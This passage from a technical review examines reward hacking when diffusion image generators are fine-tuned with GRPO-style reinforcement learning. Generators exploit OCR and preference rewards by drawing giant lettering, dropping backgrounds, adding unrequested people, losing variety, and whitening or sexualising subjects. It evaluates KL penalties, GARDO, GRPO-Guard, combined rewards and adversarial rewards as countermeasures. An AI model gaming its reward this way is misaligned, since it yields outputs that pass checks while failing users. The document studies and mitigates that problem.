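A fairer test added the learned vector to DanceGRPO without changing any other setting. With the vector, style coverage was 0.205 instead of 0.130, and the GenEval score was 0.641 instead of 0.522. But the HPS score was only 0.319 instead of 0.361, barely above the 0.310 before training. The correction protects variety, though perhaps partly by giving up most of the rise in the original reward.

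### People and cartoons that nobody asked for

Training on a preference reward can also change what a picture shows. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, using a reward model they had built from the same generator's network. By step 780, human figures were appearing in scenes even when the prompts didn't mention people. The pictures also drifted towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for realism.

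Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to score pictures containing people higher. Other rewards may do the same. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models overvalue compositions centred on people, bright lighting, high contrast and sharp detail. But the direction of a style drift seems to depend on the reward and the generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with a drift towards photorealism instead, and also reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested.

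Liu and colleagues used PickScore as a held-out metric. It rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell as training went on. This was a useful warning, but a developer cannot tell from a falling score that the problem is an extra person in a landscape. Liu and colleagues found the extra people by looking at the images, and they do not report how often this happened.

### Pictures that are meant to be unpretty

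A user may want a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that preference rewards work against such requests because they impose an average taste on everyone. To test this, the researchers took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add a few traits that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each altered prompt. Each scorer then had to pick the picture that better matched the altered prompt.

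| Scorer | Training on human preferences | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPS v3 | Yes | 38.1% |

A large language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed well with people's judgements. BLIP and CLIP, on which several preference rewards are built, could evidently interpret the prompts, so training on preferences seems to have made the later models disregard them. In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look sad, angry or afraid. When the prompt asked for anger, HPS v3 chose the angry face only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

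Generators trained on such rewards can inherit the problem. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP, failed to move closer to the requested look in about 64% of cases. It drew happy faces well but scored 0.27 for angry ones, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced more polished pictures after training on PickScore, and its success rate on the altered prompts did not decline significantly.

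Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with intentional effects such as blur or extreme exposure. For each one, a generator drew a clean picture from a description that left out the effect. HPS v3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt requested the effect, on a scale that usually runs from about 0 to 15. HPS v3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* only 5.23.

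Guo and colleagues argue that effects like blur are often deliberate, and that a generator can have a pleasing default and still obey an explicit request, as they say Google's Nano Banana does. They are responding to the objection that a default that pleases most people is sensible and that many of these effects are simply flaws. Their case is strongest for explicit requests, which most of their experiments test. They do not regard the low scores as a technical failure, because the reward models do what their developers intended. The effect on generators is therefore reward hacking only if the reward was supposed to represent what the user asked for rather than general appeal.

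### Held-out metrics with the same taste

A held-out metric reveals damage only if it does not share the reward's preferences. Chen and colleagues used eight other metrics to evaluate the FLUX.1-dev model that lost most of its style coverage under Flow-GRPO, and their results show how much the choice of metric matters.

| Measure | Before training | After training on HPS v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 |
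| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align (visual quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| DeQA | 4.456 | 4.432 |
| Aesthetics | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| CLIP (match with the prompt) | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 |

A developer who checked only ImageReward and Q-Align would conclude that the pictures had improved. The damage was clearest on GenEval, which has least in common with a preference reward. Even measures with similar names can move in opposite directions. The aesthetic rating fell here, but the Aesthetic Score rose in Hong and colleagues' HPS run, perhaps because the two studies used different aesthetic predictors and generators.

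A second preference reward can still be useful if it favours different qualities. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of programs that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that HPS v2 favours bright, detailed and colourful results, while PickScore favours dim, simple and muted ones. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that two reward models may differ even if they learned from the same human choices, but in that study reward hacking set in at a similar stage with both.

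Many reward models share some preferences. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used an editing program to vary 40 features of faces one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore (0.64), HPS v2.1 (0.68), HPS v3 (0.52) and another preference model, MPS (0.49). The correlation was weaker for ImageReward (0.30). When they trained generators on HPS v2.1 or PickScore, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. A developer who trained on one of these rewards and checked the result with another would probably see both scores rise.

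Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a shared preference with more serious consequences. They raised a reward by adjusting only the generator's starting noise, without changing its weights. The prompts did not mention race, and the starting pictures showed people from different groups. After optimisation with either HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled as White more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people. Optimisation with PickScore sexualised women in particular, raising the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Training a generator on the same scores would push it in the same direction.

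The damage can even raise a held-out metric. In the *GDRO* experiments, UnifiedReward's rating for prompt match rose as scenes lost their backgrounds.

### What human raters overlook

People can notice an unrequested figure or a bent racket that no detector was built to find. But preference rewards are trained on human judgments, so human raters may have the same biases. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, telling them that all the pictures were generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher.

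The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings. Generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 out of 100 finished about 124 points ahead of real faces with an average of 34.1, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, though by a smaller margin, they led by only about 12 points. A generator could therefore win a human comparison by drawing prettier people without making better pictures. The bias weakened but did not disappear when people were asked about image fidelity instead of aesthetic preference.

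Asking raters about one quality at a time also helps show whether improving one quality has damaged another. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) had raters judge text accuracy and visual quality separately, so better lettering could not offset a worse scene in the ratings. However, the raters were the paper's own authors, who had an interest in the outcome.

Raters who see one picture per prompt cannot tell whether a generator gives every portrait the same face. Chen and colleagues therefore showed 20 people sets of pictures from five generators and asked which set best reflected the requested variety. For lighting and colour, people chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, which agrees with the automatic measures.

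### What diversity measures overlook

Errors can raise diversity scores. Suppose a prompt asks for two boats, and the boats in two pictures overlap by 0.6 and 0.4. Chen and colleagues' formula divides the total overlap by the larger of the two boat counts, giving a similarity of 0.5 and a layout score of 0.5. If one picture has an extra boat that matches nothing, the formula divides by three, and the layout score rises to 0.67. A generator that ignored the prompt and varied its brightness at random would also score well on the tonal measure.

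These measures also cover only the kinds of variety their designers chose. A set of portraits of many distinct people could score well for variety of faces even if all of them were young women. Mannering and colleagues found the shift in age and gender by measuring those features directly.

Comparing each picture with the frozen base model's picture for the same prompt can reveal changes that neither picture shows alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses this comparison to detect the drift towards photorealism, since a photorealistic picture is not wrong in itself. The same method could detect added people or lost backgrounds if the judge checks for them. It cannot detect faults that the base model already had, such as malformed hands.

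## Does keeping the generator close to its starting point prevent the damage?

A frozen copy of the base model can reveal changes after training, and it can also restrain the generator during training through the KL penalty. The developers of Flow-GRPO found that the penalty preserved image quality while reaching almost the same reward as training without it, but a later group found that it mostly delays the damage. Both may be partly right, because the penalty can discourage changes that aren't needed for a higher reward but has less effect on changes that increase it.

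### How the penalty works

Each random denoising step draws the next picture from a bell curve of width σ × √Δt, and the trained network and the base model differ only in where they place its centre. The KL divergence is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by twice the squared width. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, rewrite this using the directions u and u₀ that the two networks compute. With t again running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), the penalty for one step is

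KL = Δt/2 × (1/σ + σ × t / (2 × (1 − t)))² × ‖u − u₀‖²

For Flow-GRPO's noise strength, σ = 0.7 × √((1 − t)/t), the penalty simplifies to about 1.58 × Δt × t/(1 − t) × ‖u − u₀‖². The same difference in direction therefore adds 81 times as much to the penalty at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1. Early in the process, the sampler adds so much noise that a small change in direction hardly affects which pictures can follow. But the early steps settle the composition, so the penalty may be less effective at stopping a generator from simplifying its scenes than from spoiling fine detail.

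Stopping training early also keeps the generator near the base model, but it keeps every change made up to that point, whether or not the change helped the reward. The penalty applies throughout training, so training tends to reverse changes that increase the penalty without earning any reward. Liu and colleagues compared training curves and concluded that the two approaches are not equivalent in practice. With a suitable penalty weight, the generator eventually reached the same high reward as without a penalty and kept its image quality, but training took longer. They tuned the weight so that the divergence from the base model stayed small and nearly constant.

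### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. They measured general quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts separate from the training tasks.

| Reward and version | Score on the rewarded task | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
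| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

For the two narrow rewards, the penalty prevented nearly all of the loss in DeQA, which is sensitive to visible distortion and damaged texture. Text accuracy was one percentage point lower than without the penalty, and the GenEval score was the same. ImageReward rose above the base model's score, but the Aesthetic Score still fell slightly.

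Even without the penalty, PickScore training did not lower the quality scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between PickScore and the measures used to check quality. But without the penalty the pictures became less varied, converging on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. The paper supports this with example pictures and reports no measure of variety.

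Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking but acknowledge that it occasionally occurs for certain prompts. Their quality scores could miss some of these cases because DrawBench consists of general prompts. For example, a generator might draw ordinary scenes as well as before but fill the picture with giant letters whenever a prompt asks for a sign.

### Is the damage the same at equal reward?

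In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (May 2026), Liang, Zhang and Yang train a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished picture, and use its predictions to judge the denoising steps. They observed that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward. But once runs with and without the penalty reached comparable rewards, the reward hacking looked similar, with missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long training takes.

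This seems to contradict the GenEval result above, where both runs scored 0.95 but had very different DeQA scores. However, the two experiments are hard to compare. Both used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between the network's output with and without the prompt. Their base model scored only 0.20 on GenEval, versus 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Their GenEval reward was also stricter, giving 1 only if a picture passed every check, while Flow-GRPO gave partial credit. Reaching a high score from such a low start probably requires a larger change to the generator, and staying close to a weaker base model preserves less quality.

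Liang and colleagues don't report the penalty weight, the reward levels at which they compared the runs, or any quality scores for the comparison, so their observation is weaker evidence than the Flow-GRPO figures. It is still consistent with the reweighting formula described earlier. In the bakery example with only detailed and plain scenes, an average score of 0.91 requires 70% plain scenes, with or without a penalty. The penalty could still prevent changes that aren't needed to reach that average, such as noise or stripes.

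In another test, He and colleagues also applied a penalty to DiffusionNFT, a training method that does not need the probability of each denoising step. They trained on GenEval and let one penalised run continue until its reward approached that of the unpenalised run. They measured variety as the average difference between the features of pictures made from the same prompt.

| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
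|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 11.78 |
| Penalty of 0.04, 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 13.87 |
| Penalty of 0.04, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 13.70 |

At 400 steps, the penalty seems to have prevented most of the damage, but part of that advantage came from the penalised run's lower reward. As that run's GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, both of its preference scores fell. PickScore ended close to its value in the unpenalised run, as Liang and colleagues would predict, while HPSv3 remained far higher, as the Flow-GRPO results would suggest. Variety dropped sharply in every run. The comparison is slightly uneven because the penalised run ended with a reward of 0.90 and the unpenalised run with 0.94.

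The two findings are therefore compatible, provided neither is treated as a general rule. At the published Flow-GRPO settings, the penalty does more than delay the damage, at least on general prompts. In other settings, a penalised generator can still lose quality as its reward rises.

People noticed damage in the *GDRO* user study, but this does not show whether a penalty prevents it, because the penalty weight in the paper's Flow-GRPO runs is unknown. Those runs took FLUX.1 to an OCR score of 0.95 in 400 steps, whereas He and colleagues, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reached 0.93 in 600 steps without a penalty and 0.86 with one. FLUX.1 may have improved faster because the penalty was weak or absent, but the generators and training set-ups differ too much to be sure.

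### Penalising only suspicious pictures

A penalty on every picture also limits real improvements. GARDO (He et al., December 2025) therefore penalises only pictures whose reward looks unreliable. For each picture, it calculates the share of other pictures in the batch that score lower on the training reward. It then calculates the same share for the Aesthetic Score and for ImageReward, and subtracts the average of these two from the training reward's share to get a suspicion value. If the training reward is OCR, a picture of a sign that beats 90% of the others on OCR but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores has a suspicion value of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65.

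At first, the penalty applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest values. This share grows by a tenth when average suspicion rises above its highest level in the previous 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when average suspicion falls below its lowest level in those rounds. In practice, the share stayed around 10%.

GARDO has two further parts. The first replaces the reference model used for the penalty with a copy of the current generator, either when the divergence passes a threshold or after 100 updates. The second encourages variety by multiplying a picture's advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with an image-recognition network. This applies only to pictures with a positive advantage, so bad pictures get no bonus for being unusual.

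The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 steps of OCR training or 2,000 steps of GenEval training. "No division" means the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation.

| Version | OCR run: reward | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval run: reward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
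| No penalty, no division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty of 0.01 on all pictures, no division | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO nearly matched the rewards of unpenalised training while avoiding most of the damage. Without the variety bonus, it avoided only about two thirds of the drop in HPSv3, so the selective penalty explains only part of the result. On GenEval, even the full method left HPSv3 below the base model's score. After 1,400 steps on OCR, the reward had risen to 0.96 and HPSv3 had slipped to 9.51.

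The ordinary penalty preserved HPSv3 scores better than GARDO did but reached lower rewards in the same number of steps. Its weight of 0.01 is not directly comparable to Flow-GRPO's 0.04, because training with it did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If that standard deviation is 0.25, leaving out the division makes the advantages four times smaller, so a weight of 0.01 restrains training about as much as 0.04 normally would.

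He and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary penalty hinders learning new skills. They trained the model on pictures with one to nine objects and then asked it for ten, which the base model got right only 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 9% with a penalty of 0.04, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. The run with a penalty of 0.04 had also learned the training task less well, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

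Replacing the reference model weakens the original safeguard, because the penalty no longer measures how far the generator has moved from the base model and many small changes can add up. GARDO relies on its other scores to identify harmful changes, so it can miss a fault that none of them detects. One of these, the Aesthetic Score, gave higher ratings to pictures with structural artifacts more often than to clean ones in the tests by Hong and colleagues. The Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are also less informative as checks on GARDO's results, because both were used to help choose which pictures to penalise.

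He and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible because the two additional reward models are small. They acknowledge that relying on such models is a limitation and leave open whether the method would be practical for video.

### Repairing the limit on updates

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace part of the damage to the clipping in Flow-GRPO, which is supposed to keep the probability ratio ρ close to 1. If d is the distance and direction from the new centre of the bell curve to the old one, and ε is the random noise added at that step, then

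log ρ = −‖d‖² / (2 × σ² × Δt) − (d · ε) / (σ × √Δt)

The first term is never positive and the second averages zero, so log ρ is negative on average. For pictures with above-average rewards, clipping takes effect only at the upper limit, and no ratio reached it in the measured Flow-GRPO runs. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the last denoising step. Training therefore kept making high-scoring pictures more likely without the restraint that clipping was meant to provide, including pictures that scored well because of a flaw in the reward.

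GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by σ × √Δt, so that log ρ becomes −d · ε. This centres the ratios and makes their spread more even across steps. The method also weights each step by 1/Δt. It reduces the variation in update size between steps from about twentyfold in Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold. The correction needs no extra network or pictures.

In the main experiments, neither the original methods nor the corrected versions used a KL penalty. The quality score below averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each relative to the base model, which scores 1.00. The original method is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1.

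| Generator and reward | Reward, original → corrected | Quality, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OCR | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, OCR | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |

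At nearly the same reward, the correction removed almost all of the measured loss in three of the four runs with narrow rewards. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion with GenEval, it removed only about a third. For PickScore, the average quality score again did not reliably reflect the damage. The score rose to 1.16 under Flow-GRPO, but the example pictures showed badly proportioned bodies and nearly identical faces across different seeds. The corrected version kept more variety and more realistic bodies. People compared 100 pairs of pictures for each of the OCR and GenEval tasks and clearly preferred the corrected version's image quality.

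Part of the benefit may come from other settings, because the corrected version used a learning rate of 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion, a third of the original version's. But when Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, centring the ratios alone considerably reduced the loss of quality.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the correction with an ordinary KL penalty of 0.04 on the OCR task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher held-out score, and it also outperformed Flow-GRPO when both used the penalty. The comparison consists of training curves for one task, so it does not show which approach would preserve more quality after much longer training. It is also not fully independent of the earlier results, because Jie Liu and Jiajun Liang co-wrote the papers on Flow-GRPO, GARDO and GRPO-Guard.

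Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove reward hacking that comes from the reward itself. If OCR software always gives giant letters higher scores, balanced updates will still push the generator towards them.

### Giving each denoising step its own credit

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step in a picture the same credit, even if one step introduced an error that a later one repaired. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, instead judge each step by how much it raises the reward. Before and after each step, the program completes the unfinished picture in five quick steps without added noise and scores the result. The change in score is the credit for that denoising step.

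If the predicted bakery sign scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 at successive stages, the gains over the three steps are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. They add up to the total improvement, 0.7, so rewarding each gain still favours a good final picture. The program then subtracts the average gain and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated across all steps and all pictures in the group. This preserves the greater weight of early steps, where most of the improvement occurs. The method keeps the KL penalty.

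Savani and colleagues report that the extra pictures increase generation time 1.8 to 2.4 times, although their table for ImageReward shows a rise from 7.9 to 29.8 seconds per round, nearly fourfold. They report that training still finished 20% to 40% sooner because it needed far fewer rounds. After 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval, the stepwise version scored 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. In a test with a reward of 80% OCR and 20% PickScore, Flow-GRPO became unstable after about 500 steps, while the stepwise version continued to improve.

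These results concern speed and stability, and the evidence on reward hacking is thin. Savani and colleagues looked for it by scoring PickScore-trained generators on GenEval and examining sample pictures. With guidance switched on, the stepwise method scored 0.71 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68, so faster learning did not make the generator worse at following prompts. But GenEval does not measure lost backgrounds or reduced variety. The intermediate scores may also be unreliable because, as Liang and colleagues point out, pictures reconstructed from early stages are blurry and unlike those that image-based scorers are normally given.

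More precise credit could speed up reward hacking. If a step enlarges the lettering and the OCR score rises, that step earns credit for a change the developer would want to avoid. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with TempFlow-GRPO, a different method that adjusts the weight of each denoising step. It raised the OCR reward much faster than Flow-GRPO, but image quality also began to fall much earlier.

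## Do combined or better rewards prevent it?

Restraining the generator does not correct errors in the reward. Developers can instead change the reward, either by adding scores that penalize known exploits or by building a score that is harder to exploit. Both approaches have reduced reward hacking in experiments, but neither has eliminated it.

### Why a second score helps, and when it fails

Giant lettering scores well on an OCR reward, but a second reward that rates the scene should give it a low score. If the model is trained to raise the sum of the two, giant lettering no longer increases the total. This works only if at least one reward falls when the image gets worse and has enough weight to offset gains in the others.

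The reweighting formula from earlier shows both conditions, with r now as the weighted sum. Suppose 90% of the base model's bakery pictures are detailed scenes, with an OCR score of 0.7 and a scene score of 0.8. Another 9% have giant lettering, with an OCR score of 1.0 and a scene score of 0.3. The last 1% show a readable sign in a glossy scene, but the baker has three arms. Neither program detects the extra arm, so these pictures score 0.9 on both. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best possible training result would be as follows.

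| Reward | Detailed scenes | Giant lettering | Three-armed baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| OCR alone | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| OCR and scene, weights of 1 and 1 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| OCR and scene, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 | 47% | 35% | 17% |

Adding the scene score at equal weight to OCR almost eliminates giant lettering but makes the three-armed baker 18 times as common. When OCR has three times the weight of the scene score, giant lettering returns as well. Real rewards share such blind spots. Hong and colleagues still found structural artifacts after combining HPS with an object detector, so they built ArtifactReward.

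Equally weighted rewards may also have unequal influence, because their scales differ. Suppose one picture scores 1.0 on OCR and 0.27 on HPS, and another scores 0.8 and 0.31. The sums are 1.27 and 1.11, so the OCR score determines which picture ranks higher, even though a 0.04 difference is large for HPS. If the program first normalises each reward within this pair, the two differences cancel out. But normalisation can also magnify noise, as in Flow-GRPO.

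Training on combined rewards can improve one score without improving the other. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports an experiment that trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on PickScore and OCR together. OCR accuracy reached 0.91, as high as with OCR alone. PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its value of 21.70 before training, whereas training on PickScore alone raised it to 22.82. OCR seems to have supplied nearly all of the useful signal.

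### Training on several rewards at once

Liang and colleagues compared separate and joint training on three rewards: CLIP for the match with the prompt, HPS v2.1 for preference and GenEval for objects. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 rounds in each run and weighted the three rewards equally in the joint runs. The table shows results for ordinary GRPO and for their own method, which uses a critic to judge half-finished pictures.

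| Reward | Before training | Critic, alone → joint | GRPO, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 → 0.277 | 0.301 → 0.280 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 → 0.313 | 0.360 → 0.339 |
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 → 0.924 | 0.962 → 0.771 |

Joint training lost part of every gain. Some of the loss probably reflects less training on each kind of prompt, since each made up only a third of the joint runs. The two methods also balanced the rewards differently, even with the same weights. The critic kept 93% of the GenEval gain and 73% of the HPS gain, while GRPO kept 75% and 89%. A developer therefore can't predict the final balance from the weights alone.

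The evidence on reward hacking consists of example pictures. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the generator often drew the right objects with little or no background, sometimes very early in training. Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes. They report that this delays and lessens the problem, but that the generator can still come to rely on shortcuts if training continues long enough. They also recommend stopping training early.

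Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, found a smaller cost when they trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval, OCR and PickScore together.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate generator for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One generator for all three | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

One generator can evidently learn all three tasks with modest losses. The comparison has no held-out metric, so it does not show whether the generator's pictures got worse in other ways.

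The joint run also did not require each picture to satisfy every score. PromptRL tags each prompt with a single reward, and only that reward scores the resulting pictures. Liang and colleagues describe an implementation that also gives each prompt a reward type, so it may work the same way. This avoids the problem of combining rewards with different scales, because the program normalises each reward separately and never adds them. But it loses the main protection of a combined reward. If only OCR scores the pictures for prompts that ask for a sign, a generator could draw giant letters for those prompts and attractive scenes for the others. Training on the aesthetic prompts can prevent this only indirectly, through the model weights that all prompts share.

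### Scores that depend on the wording of the prompt

Wang and colleagues also found that reward-trained generators scored lower when a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, a weakness that further image scores would not reveal. Rewording raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3 without reward training from 0.58 to 0.63, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.81 after training with Flow-GRPO and from 0.88 to 0.77 after training with DiffusionNFT. OCR accuracy fell less, from 0.89 to 0.86 for both trained generators. Part of the apparent improvement in handling objects and positions therefore depended on the phrasing of the training prompts.

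PromptRL's remedy is to train the generator together with a language model that rewords prompts. In each group of eight pictures, two come from the original prompt and six from reworded versions. The trained generator scored 0.94 on GenEval with the original prompts and 0.97 with its own rewriter. When Wang and colleagues left the original prompts out of training, the generator scored only 0.83 on them. However, because the rewriter and generator were trained together, the 0.97 does not show how well the generator handles phrasing from an unfamiliar source.

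### A reward that learns from the generator's tricks

A fixed reward model keeps its mistakes throughout training. Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, instead retrains the reward model as the generator trains. For each prompt, another generator, Qwen-Image, first draws eight reference pictures. The program compares PickScore's average for the references with its average for the new pictures. If the new pictures score higher, the program treats this as a warning of reward hacking and adjusts the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score references high and new pictures low.

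In theory, this makes an exploit lose value as it spreads. A perfect classifier that sees equal numbers of both kinds would give a picture the score

q(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

where q(x) is the picture's probability among the references and p(x) its probability under the generator. If giant lettering appears in 2% of references and 2% of generated pictures, it scores 0.5. If it spreads to 50% of generated pictures, its score drops to about 0.04. A lightly adjusted PickScore is far from this ideal, but the pressure goes in the same direction.

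Twelve people compared images from Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO, with 100 prompts for each reward and three judgements per comparison. The two methods had nearly the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, but the raters preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO in 70.0% of comparisons. After training to render text, both had an OCR accuracy of 0.91, and the raters preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO in 85.3% of comparisons.

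The second result provides little evidence about retraining the reward, because the method cannot retrain OCR software in this way. For text, it instead adds a fixed CLIP score for similarity to the reference pictures, so the win is evidence for a well-chosen second reward. The rival also appears to have trained without a KL penalty, since a version with one is listed separately and had lower rewards, 21.84 for PickScore and 0.80 for OCR. Raters might have found fewer faults in that version's pictures.

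Compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3, the generator trained on the adjusted PickScore still lost image quality, and the one trained for text lost a little in aesthetics. To avoid these biases, the paper replaces the preference reward with a small classifier built on DINOv2, a general image-recognition network that stays frozen. The classifier learns to tell reference images from generated ones, using both the whole image and random patches. Raters preferred the generator trained this way to the original for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and it also did better on quality and match with the prompt. OCR accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 without any OCR reward, far short of the 0.91 reached with a text reward. A broad reward seems safer here, but it improves individual skills less than a reward aimed at them.

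The generator also learns the style of its references. Given anime pictures, it learned to draw anime, which the paper presents as a useful way to customise style. But a fault or quirk common among the references will not lower a picture's score.

### Scores for a whole batch

The classifier scores one picture at a time, although what it has learned depends on how common a feature is. A reward can also measure a batch directly, for example by comparing its overall statistics with those of real photographs, so it could penalise images for being too similar to each other.

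Training still needs a number for each picture. One way to get it is to remove each picture in turn and see how the batch's score changes. Suppose 20% of real photographs have plain backgrounds but six of ten generated pictures do, and the penalty is the difference between the shares, 0.4. Removing a plain picture lowers the generated share to 5/9 and the penalty to 0.36, while removing a detailed one raises them to 6/9 and 0.47. So the detailed pictures get a positive reward and the plain ones a negative reward. In a batch with too few plain backgrounds, the signs would be reversed.

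Batch statistics are noisy when batches are small, and a good average match can hide errors in individual images, as it did with finger counts and the Fréchet Inception Distance. A batch score could therefore complement an anatomy reward but not replace it.

### Discounting fragile gains

A reward model may give a picture a high score because of a faint pattern that a tiny change would destroy. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, reduce the value of such patterns without retraining the reward model. If g is the reward's gradient at picture x, they train on

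r(x − ρ × g / ‖g‖)

instead of r(x). This moves the picture a small distance ρ in the direction that lowers its reward fastest, then scores the result. Suppose a grainy picture scores 0.9 but falls to 0.6 after this change, while a clean one falls only from 0.8 to 0.75. The ordinary reward favours the grain and the smoothed one favours the clean picture. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in their worst direction before drawing the picture, so gains that depend on an exact setting of the weights count for less too.

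Kim and Sim added this to several methods that train on the reward's gradient, with HPS as the reward. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with DRaFT-LV and with AlignProp, a method related to DRaFT that sends the gradient back through a random number of steps.

| Version | HPS v2.1 × 100 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
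| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, smoothed | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, smoothed | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

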